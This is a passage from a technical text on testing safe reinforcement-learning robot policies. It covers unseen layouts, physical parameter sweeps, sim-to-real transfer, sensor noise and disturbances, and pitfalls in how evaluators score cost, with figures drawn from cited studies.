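The danger was part of the reward, so none of these agents trained under a cost constraint. The experiment is good evidence that agents memorise how to stay safe, but it does not compare constrained algorithms.

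### Ten new random seeds

A test on "unseen seeds" can be much weaker than a test on unseen layouts. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) introduced FOCOPS, an algorithm that finds the best policy update within the cost limit and then fits the neural network to it. They argued that the usual split into training, validation and test data does not suit reinforcement learning, and instead tested their trained policies on ten random seeds not used in training.

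A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. In Safety Gym, a new seed produces new layouts. The FOCOPS test used six simulated robots that walk, hop or swim under a speed limit, with no objects around them. For these robots, a new seed changes only small details, such as the starting posture and any randomness in the robot's actions. The environment setting x stays the same, so the test checks whether a result depended on particular random numbers.

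Even in this mild test, the FOCOPS policy exceeded its limit on three of the six robots. Its mean cost was 105.2 against a limit of 103.1 for the four-legged ant, 158.4 against 152.0 for the half-cheetah (a two-legged runner), and 21.6 against 20.1 for the humanoid. The 95% confidence interval includes the limit for the ant and the half-cheetah, but not for the humanoid, whose mean cost was 7% over.

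Part of the excess may come from how Zhang and colleagues selected the policies. For each algorithm, they took the training run with the highest return among those that ended within the limit. A run whose true cost is slightly above the limit can qualify if its last training episodes happen to have low costs, and it is then likely to exceed the limit in new episodes. Zhang and colleagues based their conclusion on reward, where FOCOPS beat the other three constrained algorithms on five of the six robots.

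### Obstacles near the edge

Moeini and colleagues designed a test in which blending known solutions should not be enough. In SafeDarkRoom, mentioned earlier for its separate test settings, the agent starts at the centre of a 9×9 grid that contains a goal and, in their example, 25 obstacles. It senses only its own position. It discovers an obstacle by stepping on it, which costs 1. With d for a cell's distance from the centre, the probability that a cell receives an obstacle is:

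- in training, proportional to e^(−αd), which favours the centre
- in the test, proportional to e^(αd), which favours the edge

Goals follow the same pattern. Moeini and colleagues prove that the training and test distributions stop overlapping as α grows without limit, but their experiments use α = 0.5. At that value, the formula puts the goal in the outermost ring of cells in a little under a fifth of training tasks and about three fifths of test tasks. An agent will therefore have met goals at the edge during training. Maps with most of their obstacles near the edge would be much rarer in training, so they are the new part of the test.

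They also held out speed targets for two running robots. The targets ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 times a base speed, in steps of 0.05, and the test used values missing from training. Moeini and colleagues class these tasks as unseen but in-distribution (unseen values inside the training range, in the table above) and consider them easier than the moved obstacles.

The agent's weights stay fixed during the test, but it still learns about each new task because its input includes a record of its earlier episodes there, with their rewards and costs. The training set-up for SafeDarkRoom allows for 50 episodes of up to 30 steps each. An agent that stepped on an obstacle in episode 3 can avoid it in episode 4. The measured cost therefore depends on when the evaluator starts counting, as it does for a robot that keeps training. Only the first episode shows how safe the agent is before it has any experience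 of the new task.

Moeini and colleagues account for this in their problem definition, which requires the expected cost to stay within budget in every episode, not just at the end. They found that as the record grew, their agent earned more reward and incurred less cost, with both moved obstacles and held-out speeds. They also varied the budget, which the agent receives as an input. The highest cost in any episode followed the budget closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it.

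A rival method, which learned by imitating the training histories of PPO-Lag agents, also adapted in SafeDarkRoom, though more slowly. In a version with a simulated robot and continuous movement, its reward rose but its cost did not fall. Two other methods, which could update their weights during the test, did not learn to behave safely either.

### Household robots in changed scenes

Recent tests of large robot models change the look of a scene more often than its layout. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned such models with a Lagrangian method, using a large collection of computer-generated homes. The robot has to find objects, pick them up, or do both. It incurs costs for events such as getting stuck in a corner, knocking over fragile things or touching a hot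 stove.

They set the cost limit at 20% of the cost a similar model incurred after fine-tuning for success alone. For the object-finding task, that is 0.2 × 11.6, or about 2.32 per episode. They then tested the model with new colours, lighting and materials. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) ran a similar test with SafeVLA and their own method, but without new materials. The table gives the mean cost per episode on the navigation task in both studies.

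| Scene | SafeVLA, from Zhang and colleagues | SafeVLA, from Tayal and Nambi | ShieldVLA, from Tayal and Nambi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.85 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| New colours | 3.10 | 3.42 | 1.17 |
| New lighting | 2.49 | 2.33 | 0.91 |
| New materials | 2.98 | not tested | not tested |
| All changes together | 3.21 | 3.27 | 0.77 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that SafeVLA remains largely safe under these changes. That is a fair conclusion relative to models without safety training, whose costs were several times higher even in unchanged scenes. But SafeVLA stays within the cost limit of 2.32 in the unchanged scenes and exceeds it in all four changed conditions. Its cost rose by 59% on average, while its success rate fell only from 86.5% to an average of about 82%.

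Some of the results look noisy. On the task of picking up objects, SafeVLA's cost rose from 0.37 to 1.82 with new colours, but only to 0.41 when colours, lighting and materials all changed together. There is no obvious reason why further changes should cancel the effect of new colours, so small differences between these conditions deserve little weight.

On a small wheeled robot, Tayal and Nambi found that SafeVLA's cost rose from 14.6 to about 22.7 in every changed condition. ShieldVLA's cost was 6.9 in the original condition and between 5.7 and 10.7 in the changed ones. They credit ShieldVLA's safety critic, a network that estimates how close the robot is to danger, and suggest that its estimates become more cautious when images look unfamiliar. But the critic is used only in training, so it cannot intervene during the test, though the policy may have learned from it to keep a greater distance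 from obstacles.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to a structural test when they used the same method to train a model in simplified one-room scenes, without the awkward corners, fragile collections and other dangers of the full set. On the object-finding task, this model had a cost of 5.01 and a success rate of 64.5%, compared with 1.85 and 86.5% for the model trained on the full set. The simplified scenes differ in both the number of rooms and the dangers they contain, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. But it suggests that a cost constraint is of limited use if the training scenes rarely contain the relevant dangers.

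Zhang and colleagues also gave the robot unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. SafeVLA's mean cost was 2.20, compared with 71.68 for the model fine-tuned for success alone, largely because that model collided repeatedly. SafeVLA often explored for a while and then mostly stopped moving, which Kenton and colleagues would have counted as an acceptable failure.

### How test settings leak into training

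A held-out test loses its value if its results influence the policy. The most obvious leak is a layout that appears in both the training and test sets, but the developer's choices can leak information even when the sets share no layouts.

Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints (copies of the policy at different points in training), and each has a true cost of 26 on the test layouts, just over the budget of 25. The developer measures the cost of all ten there, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten measurements will average about 22.9, and the chance that at least one is within budget is about 97%. If the developer keeps the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost and reports that measurement, a policy that is over budget will most likely look safe.

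The same thing happens with hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm that a developer chooses by hand, such as network size or how fast a Lagrangian penalty rises. Safety add-ons have such settings too. With a blocker like that of Kenton and colleagues, a lower threshold blocks more actions, which tends to reduce both catastrophes and the number of levels solved. If the developer picks the threshold that gives the best test results, the test no longer measures how well the blocker works on new levels.

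The cost margin, which a developer creates by training with a budget below 25, is the easiest choice to overlook. If the developer tries several training budgets and keeps the largest one that passes the test, the margin is tuned to those test layouts and may be too small for others.

The remedy is to make all such choices on a third group of layouts, called a validation set. Moeini and colleagues compared memory lengths and network sizes on tasks with obstacles near the edge, the same kind they used for their main results. Such comparisons are informative, but if they guide the final design, the test needs a further set of tasks.

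Software can also leak test data into the agent unintentionally. Many training programs, including the one for FOCOPS, rescale the robot's observations using a running mean and standard deviation. If the program keeps updating these during the test, the same observation gradually produces different network inputs, and perhaps different actions, even though the network's weights stay fixed. The evaluator has to freeze these statistics along with the weights.

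### A split for the hazard robot

For the robot with a budget of 25, the evaluator could generate the following layouts before training begins. The numbers of layouts are illustrative, since a later section covers how many are needed to support a claim.

| Set | Layouts | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6, 7, 9 or 10 scattered zones | 1,000 | Learning |
| Validation, familiar | Same rule, new positions | 200 | Choosing checkpoints and hyperparameters |
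| Validation, shifted | 12 scattered zones | 200 | Choosing the cost margin |
| In-distribution test | Same rule as training, new positions | 500 | Detecting memorisation |
| Test inside the range | 8 scattered zones | 500 | Checking an unseen value |
| Test outside the range | 14 scattered zones, and 18 | 500 of each | Finding where the policy goes over budget |
| Structural test | 8 zones in a row, with one gap | 500 | Checking a new arrangement |

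The evaluator should save the coordinates of the zones as well as the seeds, because a new version of the simulator may turn the same seed into a different layout. The goals can stay random, as long as the robot runs several episodes on each layout to average out the goals' effect.

The developer trains policies with budgets of 25, 20 and 15 on the training set and writes down a rule for choosing among them, such as taking the policy with the highest reward among those that cost at most 23 on both validation sets. The developer then freezes the chosen policy and runs each test once.

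Suppose the chosen policy costs 18 per episode on its training layouts and 20 on new ones of the same kind. The gap of 2 suggests slight memorisation, and the policy is well within budget. It costs 20 with 8 scattered zones, 27 with 14 and 36 with 18, so it goes over budget somewhere between 8 and 14 zones. In validation it cost at most 23 with 12 zones, which narrows the range to between 12 and 14.

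With 8 zones in a row, the cost is 31, which is 11 more than with 8 scattered zones. The number and size of the zones are the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the arrangement. The developer can claim that the policy keeps its average cost within budget on floors with 6 to 10 scattered zones, but not on floors where the zones form a barrier.

The developer may then add some barriers to the training set, or train with a smaller budget, and try again. From then on, the layouts with a row of zones belong to the validation data, since their results have shaped the policy. The next test needs an arrangement the developer has not tried, such as a ring of zones around the centre.

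## Testing under changed masses, friction and other physical parameters

A robot can exceed its cost budget even on a familiar floor plan if it carries a heavier load or its wheels lose grip. Because mass and friction are numerical, an evaluator can run a parameter sweep, changing them in small steps and running the same frozen policy at each step to find out how much change the policy tolerates.

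### Sweeping one parameter

Suppose the robot with a budget of 25 has a nominal mass of 5 kg, and a buyer wants it to carry loads of up to 2 kg. The test then has to reach at least 7 kg, or 1.4 times nominal. The evaluator extends the range up to 1.5, to see whether any room remains beyond the buyer's needs, and down to 0.8, in case a later model has a lighter battery. Such physical reasons are worth writing down before the test, because the range strongly affects the result, and hardly any policy fails a sweep as narrow as 0.99 to 1.01.

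The evaluator runs the frozen policy for 100 episodes at each mass. Every mass gets the same 100 layouts and random seeds, so that a difference in cost comes from the mass and not from an easier set of floors. The results might look like this:

| Mass relative to nominal | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 24 | 27 | 33 | 48 |

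On a plot of cost against mass, the curve rises above the budget of 25 between 1.2 and 1.3. The safe interval is the unbroken range around the nominal value in which the policy stays within budget, here 0.8 to 1.2. For the buyer, this means the robot is safe with loads of up to 1 kg, but not 2 kg. A few more runs between 1.2 and 1.3 would locate the crossing more precisely. The policy is still well within budget at 0.8, so the evaluator should mention that the lower end of the interval is only where the sweep stopped.

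The interval is more informative than the share of values at which the policy passes, because that share depends on which values the evaluator tests. This policy passes at five of eight masses, or 63%, but it would have passed at 100% if the evaluator had stopped at 1.2.

The evaluator should plot reward as well, since a robot that is too heavy to move incurs hardly any cost. It also matters that the simulated change resembles the real one. A load on the robot's roof raises its centre of gravity as well as its mass, whereas a higher body density in the simulator's model file only makes the robot heavier. (The diabetes controllers discussed later face a similar test, in which the parameters describe a patient's body.)

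### Training on the wrong parameter

Sweeps are also useful for comparing training methods. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared six methods on five tasks from the Real-World RL Suite. In one task, a cart swings up a pole. In the others, a two-legged walker or a four-legged robot has to walk or run. A step is unsafe if the cart leaves its permitted stretch of track, the walker's joints move too fast, or the four-legged robot's joint angles are too large. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the budget is 100 per 1,000-step episode, so the agent may be unsafe in up to 10% of steps.

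For each robot, the experiments varied one physical parameter around its nominal value. They also included two sets of policies trained with domain randomization. One set trained with the same parameter varied over the middle half of the test range, and the other trained with a different parameter varied instead.

| Robot | Parameter in the test | Nominal | Test range | Training range, same parameter | Training range, different parameter |
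|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.875 to 1.125 | Pole mass, 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Walker | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.40 | Friction, 0.40 to 1.00 |
| Four-legged robot | Torso density | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 | 750 to 1,250 | Friction, 1.00 to 2.00 |

The changes, such as shortening a walker's torso to a third of its intended length, are larger than any manufacturing error would cause. The test therefore compares the methods under stress and does not measure how often a robot would fail in use.

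The other four methods trained only at the nominal value. Standard safe training used CRPO, and the remaining three modified it. The main one, which Queeney and Benosman call risk-averse model uncertainty, calculates five altered versions of each simulated movement, in which each coordinate's change is up to 20% larger or smaller. It then estimates the future cost of each version and averages the five estimates, giving more weight to higher costs. By their formula, the highest gets about 46% of the weight and the lowest about 6%. A risk-neutral variant weights all five equally. In adversarial training, a second agent that tries to raise the cost takes control 5% of the time, but only during training.

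The table pools results from all tasks and settings, with five policies trained per method on each task and ten episodes run per policy in each setting. It shows reward and cost relative to standard safe training.

| Training method | Within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Risk-averse | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Risk-neutral | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
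| Domain randomization, same parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

The 51% for standard training is about what would be expected from policies with no safety margin. If a policy's cost is exactly at the budget of 100 at the nominal torso length and rises steadily with length, the policy passes at every shorter length and fails at every longer one, so it passes on half of a range centred on the nominal value. The percentage does not prove this explanation, because a policy that tolerates small changes in both directions and fails at both ends of the range could get the same score.

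Training a walker on many different levels of friction did almost nothing to keep it safe when its torso length changed. The difference between 51% and 55% may well be chance, and the average cost was even slightly higher. But if Queeney and Benosman had tested only on friction, the policies might have looked robust because they had been trained on it. An evaluator should therefore ask which parameters the developer randomized and test at least one other. A friction sweep can support a claim that a policy is robust to changes in friction, but not that it is robust to physical changes in general.

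The 76% combines results from inside and outside the training range. If the test settings are evenly spaced, about half of them lie inside that range. If the policies passed at all of those, they passed at only 52% of the settings outside it. If they failed at some settings inside the range, they passed at more than 52% of those outside. The combined figure is consistent with both cases, so it is better to report the two parts separately.

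The two best methods performed about equally well overall. Adversarial training was safer on the four-legged robot's two tasks, and the risk-averse method was safer on the other three. The risk-averse method has a practical advantage because it needs neither a simulator with adjustable physics nor an adversary, which could be dangerous when training on a real machine.

### Combinations that single sweeps miss

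A policy can pass a sweep of mass and a sweep of friction and still fail when both change together. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a drag force of b times its speed slows the robot down. If the robot has mass m and cuts its motor at speed v, it loses b/m of its speed for every metre it travels, so it coasts for

distance = mv/b

The table gives this distance as a multiple of the nominal one.

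| | Half the mass | Nominal mass | 1.5 times the mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the drag | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Nominal drag | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 times the drag | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.0 |

If the policy cuts the motor early enough to leave room for 2.5 times the nominal distance, the robot slides into the hazard zone only when it is heavy and the drag is low. Varying mass and drag one at a time tests only the middle row and the middle column, and the policy passes at all five of those settings.

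A joint grid tests every combination of parameter values, but the number of settings grows quickly. Three parameters at ten values each make 1,000 settings, whereas separate sweeps need only 30. A compromise is to run the separate sweeps and add the corners of the grid, where every parameter is at one end of its range. For three parameters, this adds only eight settings. It would catch the failure in the example, but not one that occurs only at untested combinations inside the grid.

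Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, varied mass and friction together on the Point robot from Safety-Gymnasium. They trained policies called guides, which learn to move around an arena safely without a goal to reach, so that the guides can later help train other agents. To make some guides more robust, they added random noise to the guides' actions during training, let an adversary interfere with the actions, or rewarded less predictable behaviour. They then tested the guides on all 64 combinations of eight masses and eight friction levels, each ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal. Friction here means the force that slows the robot down, like the drag in the example.

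For each arena, the next table compares the guide trained without noise to the guide with the lowest mean cost in that arena. The worst-10% column is the average cost over the worst tenth of the settings (a conditional value at risk, which a later section explains).

| Arena and budget | Guide | Worst setting | Worst 10% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard, budget 5 | No noise | 805.1 | 780.2 | 316.7 |
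| | Noise of 0.29 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Five hazards, budget 8 | No noise | 862.6 | 856.2 | 268.6 |
| | Noise of 0.29 | 95.7 | 59.7 | 18.1 |
| Eight hazards and eight vases, budget 25 | No noise | 536.9 | 457.9 | 89.3 |
| | Noise of 0.12 | 89.7 | 77.2 | 34.2 |

In the simplest arena, the best guide stays within budget at all 64 settings. In the other two, even the best guide's mean cost across the settings exceeds the budget. Most of the guides had learned to be safe under the original physics, so the changes in mass and friction probably account for much of the excess.

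The results are weaker evidence about which training method is best. Zubia and colleagues tested only one guide of each type and warn against using these costs to compare levels of noise. In the simplest arena, for instance, a guide trained with noise of 0.12 had a mean cost of 438.1, worse than the guide trained without noise. The best guides in the table are also the best of 15 per arena, picked in hindsight, so a newly trained guide would probably do worse.

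Some of the failures were concentrated in very few settings. One guide in the simplest arena, trained with a small reward for unpredictability, had a mean cost of 13.2 over 64 settings and a worst cost of 594.2. That worst setting accounts for 70% of the total cost. The other 63 average about 4.0, so the guide's mean cost would have been within the budget of 5 if the grid had skipped that setting. A smooth curve drawn through a few widely spaced values can hide a failure like this, so it is worth adding settings wherever neighbouring costs differ sharply.

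The effect of changing a physical parameter also depended on the direction of the change. When Zubia and colleagues plotted the average guide's cost in the five-hazard arena, now with a goal to reach, the hardest combination appeared to be the highest mass with the lowest friction. The coasting distance triples at this combination in the example above, and separate sweeps of mass and friction would not have included it. If a test range extends equally far on both sides of the nominal value, half of its settings may therefore be easier than the nominal one.

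A small flaw in the grid is that its eight evenly spaced values from 0.5 to 1.5 skip the nominal setting of 1.0. The nearest values are about 0.93 and 1.07. An odd number of values would include 1.0 and show directly whether the policy was within budget before anything changed.

A frozen policy that passes on the whole grid may still perform poorly when paired with another agent. In the simplest arena, the cost of the guide trained with noise of 0.29 never exceeded 3.2. But when the guide helped to train a new agent there, taking control after the first unsafe event, the new agent's initial cost in the worst setting was 195% higher than that of an agent that learned from scratch. The grid had tested the guide only in situations that its own actions led to, and the new agent's actions led to different ones.

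### Changing everything at once

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction together in four tasks with the Point and Car robots from Safety-Gymnasium. At the start of each training episode, the simulator multiplied each parameter by a random number between 0.3 and 1.7. During testing, it drew each multiplier either from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, so all five parameters were outside the training range in every episode. They trained three policies per method and tested each for 100 episodes.

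Their own method estimates the current physics while the robot moves. Before training the policy, they fit a set of neural networks to 1,000 recorded episodes, so that a weighted sum of the networks' outputs predicts the robot's next state. In a new episode, the program calculates the weights from the latest movements and passes them to the policy as an input. When the robot is near a hazard, the policy proposes several actions, and a shield removes those predicted to bring the robot too close. The required distance is larger if recent predictions have been inaccurate. They also change the training objective to discourage actions with a high expected cost.

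None of this changes the policy's parameters during the test, so the policy counts as frozen. But the program collects prediction errors during the first 100 steps of each episode and applies the safety margin based on them only afterwards. An evaluator should therefore record the cost of those 100 steps separately.

Kwon and colleagues plot the out-of-distribution results as return against cost rate, the percentage of steps that incur a cost. Their full method combined high returns with low cost rates on all four tasks. CPO and Sauté also had low cost rates but lower returns. The remaining methods gave inconsistent results, even though they received the true parameter values as inputs and the full method had to infer them.

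This is good evidence about which methods handle large changes best, but it does not give a safe parameter range for any of them. Each of the five parameters has a low and a high range, which makes 32 combinations, so 100 episodes include only about three of each. The plot pools them all, so a failure on heavy, slippery robots would raise the average, but the plot would not show why. The layout stayed the same in Circle, but on the other three tasks the test also added two hazards to the arena, which may account for some of the extra cost.

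Kwon and colleagues set the cost limit to zero, and no method met it even in training. Late in training, the full method's cost rate ranged from 0.50% to 2.65%, or about 5 to 27 unsafe steps per 1,000, depending on the robot, the task and the number of proposed actions. A test with this limit can rank methods by how much cost they incur, but it cannot show which changes in physics push a policy over budget, because the policies were already over budget in training.

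Variable physics is hard for constrained algorithms even within the training range. In a separate comparison on the Point robot, Kwon and colleagues trained six existing algorithms once with fixed parameters and once with parameters that changed every episode. With changing parameters, the average return over training fell from 25.87 to 16.49 and the cost rose from 18.0 to 38.41, even though the algorithms were given the parameter values. If a policy fails at one setting in a sweep, it is therefore worth training another policy on that setting alone, as with the crowded layouts in the previous section.

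The simulator can also limit the range of parameter values that can be tested. In the Circle task, low damping made the physics engine unstable, so Kwon and colleagues tested only high damping there. Costs from an unstable simulation are meaningless, so an evaluator who sees a sudden jump in cost at one end of a sweep should first check that the robot's movements are still physically plausible.

With more parameters, testing a full grid of settings becomes infeasible. Kwon and colleagues also tested a running robot with 14 variable parameters, such as friction and the lengths of its body parts. Ten values of each would make 10¹⁴ settings, and even the corners, where every parameter is at its minimum or maximum, number 16,384. The practical alternative is to test random settings, which can estimate the safe fraction (the share of settings in which the policy is within budget) for any number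 of parameters. But random settings can miss a small region of failure. If a policy fails in 1/64 of the range, the evaluator needs about 190 random settings for a 95% chance of hitting that region at least once.

### Changes that the simulator leaves out

A sweep can vary only what the simulator models. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compares its method, which stayed within budget most often in RobustRLlib's drawer task, with domain randomization on two real robots, a small race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The policies were trained entirely in simulation, then run five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. On both robots, the policies trained with domain randomization went far over the budget they had kept in simulation.

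As and colleagues derive a bound that helps to explain this. With C for the expected discounted cost, it has the form

C in reality ≤ average C in simulation + γL/(1 − γ) × D

D is the average distance between the robot's state after a step in the simulator and its state after the same step in reality. L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the robot's state changes by one unit. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the bound multiplies D by 99L, so it allows a large difference in cost even when the error at each step is small. The bound is a worst case, and the real difference may be much smaller. But it shows why a policy that uses its whole budget in simulation is not guaranteed to stay within budget in reality.

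Randomizing over a wider range does not always solve the problem. In a race car simulation, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter in three steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy still exceeded its cost budget in the test at every width. The test simulator included effects that the training simulator could not reproduce at any throttle setting, so this was another, more severe case of randomizing the wrong parameter.

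SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever the randomized simulators predict different next states, which makes the robot drive more cautiously. It stayed within budget on both real robots and on all six simulated test tasks, while domain randomization exceeded the budget on all six. The result on the real robots is weaker evidence than it seems, because the real robot was also part of the validation data. As and colleagues describe tuning the penalty on it, starting with a strong penalty and reducing it until the real cost is close to the budget.

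In the same experiments, Queeney and Benosman's risk-averse method followed its commands on the real Go1 in only 12% of trials and fell over in the rest, although it had stayed within budget in 80% of Queeney and Benosman's own tests. As and colleagues used the method's default settings, so some tuning might have helped. But a sweep of torso density in one simulator was clearly a poor guide to how the method would do on this robot.

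An evaluator without a real robot can still imitate the race car test by training the agent in a simple simulator and testing it in a more detailed one. If the detailed simulator includes effects that the simple one lacks, such as tyre slip or motor delay, the test can reveal some errors that no parameter sweep in the simple simulator could.

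## Testing under disturbances and sensor noise

A changed mass stays the same for a whole episode, but wind gusts and sensor errors can change from one time step to the next. To test a policy against such disturbances, the evaluator includes their type and strength in the environment setting x and samples the individual values at random. C(π, x) is then the policy's expected cost at, for example, a given level of sensor noise.

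### Three places to intervene

A disturbance can enter at three points. A push moves the robot's body directly. A changed action alters the policy's command before it reaches the motors, so the wheels might deliver 9 newtons instead of the commanded 10. A changed observation alters only the policy's input.

Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, applied all three disturbances to the cart that balances a pole. The tests pushed the top of the pole, changed the action by adding a force to the cart, and changed the observation by adding errors to the readings of position, angle and speed.

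Researchers do not always use the same names for these interventions. A "dynamics" disturbance in Glossop's tests is an outside force, but Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, use "dynamics uncertainty" for random changes to the pole's length or a drone's mass. It is safer to describe the intervention in full. For the hazard robot, three complete descriptions might be:

| Intervention | Type | Size | Timing | In training? |
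|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push on the body | Impulse, sideways | 10 N | 0.2 seconds, once per episode, at a random moment | No |
| Changed action | White noise on the motor force | Standard deviation of 0.5 N | New value every 0.1 seconds | Yes, at 0.2 N |
| Changed observation | Step: distances read too long | 10 cm | From 20 seconds to the end | No |

Noise sizes need physical units because the same number can mean very different things for different sensors. Wan and colleagues multiply standard normal noise by a factor ε and add it to every reading. In the simulator's units, ε = 1 gives a typical error of 1 metre in the cart's position and 1 radian, or 57 degrees, in the pole's angle. They vary ε from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Because normal noise is symmetrical, −0.5 and 0.5 are the same test, so these 21 settings cover only ten strengths of noise plus zero.

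Disturbances with the same name can differ in timing. Glossop's impulses last two time steps, while Wan and colleagues' impulse starts at step 20, lasts 80 steps and then fades by 10% per step. Durations are clearer in seconds, since two steps last 0.2 seconds if the policy acts ten times per second and 0.04 seconds if it acts fifty times per second.

Training with a disturbance can help or hurt an agent's test performance. Gu and colleagues added noise to a running robot's observations and actions, and plain PPO lost reward fastest when it had trained without the noise. Glossop found that adding noise in training usually didn't help and often hurt, with observation noise reducing reward almost to zero. These results are for reward, and neither pattern is reliable enough to assume for cost.

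### Why steady disturbances do more damage

Glossop's agents coped fairly well with white noise on their actions and observations, but a step disturbance, which starts and stays, caused large drops in reward at much lower magnitudes. Simple mechanics explains much of the difference. If a force F acts on a robot of mass m for n time steps of length Δt, and friction and the policy's corrections are ignored, then

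- a steady force changes the robot's speed by n × FΔt/m
- a force that randomly switches direction at each step typically changes it by √n × FΔt/m

A 10 N force on a 5 kg robot changes its speed by 0.2 metres per second in each 0.1-second step. After 25 steps, a steady force has changed the speed by 5 metres per second and a random one by about 1, because most of the random pushes cancel out.

Brief disturbances are easier still for agents to handle. PPO's reward held up under a steady extra force on the cart until the force exceeded 5 N, while Glossop's tests of two-step forces went as high as 110 N. Two-step observation errors, even very large ones, had no effect on any agent, probably because they ended before the cart could move far. But every agent had difficulty balancing the pole when the observation error rose and fell in a repeating wave. An agent that tolerates brief sensor errors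 may therefore still fail when a sensor drifts.

### Scoring cost from the true state

When a test adds noise to the observations, the cost has to be calculated from the robot's true position. Evaluators who calculate the cost themselves, for example in a task that has constraints but no cost signal, can easily make the mistake of using the logged observations, which are convenient but contain the noise.

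Suppose the hazard robot steers to keep its sensor reading at 8 cm of clearance from the zones it passes, and it spends 40 steps per episode passing zones. If the evaluator makes the sensor read 10 cm too long, the robot still steers for a reading of 8 cm, so its true clearance is −2 cm and it spends those 40 steps inside a zone. Its true cost is then 40, which exceeds the budget of 25, but the cost calculated from the observations is 0.

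Noisy readings can also make a safe policy look unsafe. Suppose a robot spends 15 steps deep inside hazard zones and 100 steps 5 cm outside them. If the sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm, about 16 of those 100 readings will wrongly place the robot inside a zone. The measured cost will then be about 31, although the true cost is 15.

A quick check is to park the robot outside every zone, switch on the sensor noise and run an episode. If the recorded cost is above zero, the noise is affecting the cost calculation.

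### Commanded and executed actions

Some constraints limit the action itself, such as the force a motor may deliver. When the test disturbs the action, the evaluator can apply the limit to either the force the policy commanded or the force the motor delivered, and this choice may affect whether the agent is judged to have violated the constraint.

Whether a policy stays within its budget can depend on whether the cost is computed from the commanded force or the executed force, which includes the disturbance. Suppose the limit is 10 N, each step above it costs 1, and the budget is 25 per episode. The policy commands 9.5 N on 40 steps of an episode and less on the others, and the disturbance adds 1 N on those 40 steps, so the executed force reaches 10.5 N. The cost is 40 for the executed force, which is over budget, and 0 for the commanded force. If the policy instead commands 10.5 N on those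 steps and the disturbance subtracts 1 N, the cost is 40 for the commanded force and 0 for the executed force.

The executed force is the right one to check if the limit exists to protect the motor, and the commanded force is the right one if the limit exists to test whether the policy respects a rule about what it may request. The report on the test must state which force the evaluator used. It should also mention any clipping, because if the simulator caps every force at 10 N after adding the disturbance, the executed force can never break the limit.

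### Violations and control performance in safe-control-gym

Yuan and colleagues used safe-control-gym to measure constraint violations in one experiment and robustness in another. In the first, they recorded the fraction of time that a cart and pole violated a constraint as the controllers received more training data. Two controllers that started with a model of the cart and pole needed far less data than the reinforcement learning agents. One was a predictive controller, which plans ahead with the model, uses data to correct the model, and keeps a wider margin where its predictions are uncertain. The other used a control barrier function, a filter that makes unsafe inputs safe while changing them as little as possible.

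After training, PPO with a safety layer, which learns to correct actions that would break a constraint, satisfied the constraints about as well as these two. Plain PPO also learned to violate them less often but did not match the model-based controllers. When a drone had to follow a path that went beyond its constraints, the predictive controller followed the path less accurately to stay within them. PPO with a safety layer neither followed the path nor fully kept to the constraints.

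To test robustness, Yuan and colleagues varied the length of the pole and the noise on the input force. They compared plain PPO with a version trained on random pole lengths and with RAP, which trains an agent against a population of adversaries that disturb its input. Training on random lengths outperformed plain PPO under both changes. RAP was robust to input noise but not to a changed pole length. Similarly, training on varied friction did not protect walking robots from a changed torso.

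The robustness comparison did not include the classical controllers, but Yuan and colleagues tested some of them separately with an incorrect model. A linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller calculated from a linear model of the machine, still balanced the pole when the model's parameters were 50% too high.

Yuan and colleagues describe the robustness results in terms of "total costs", which are almost certainly control costs and not safety costs. The control cost in this suite is a weighted sum of squared errors:

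control cost = ½ × sum over all steps of [Q × (state − target state)² + R × (input − reference input)²]

Q and R are weights, which are matrices in the full version because the state has several components. A policy can score lower on this number than another policy and still violate the constraint more often. Suppose the cart has to stay within 1 metre of the centre. If it stays 0.5 metres off-centre for 250 steps, its squared position errors add up to 62.5, but it never violates the constraint. If it swings out to 1.1 metres for five steps and spends almost all the rest at the centre, the sum could easily be below 20, with five violations.

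RAP's results therefore show how well it balances the pole under each change, but its violations might follow a different pattern. An evaluator could check by repeating the experiment and counting violations, since the simulator returns the constraint values at every step.

Glossop's follow-up at the Vector Institute also measured reward but not constraint satisfaction. Plain PPO had the highest reward most often. RARL, which trains against a single adversary, did best under white noise on the actions. RAP was often less stable than the others, so its resistance to input noise may depend on how it is trained and tested.

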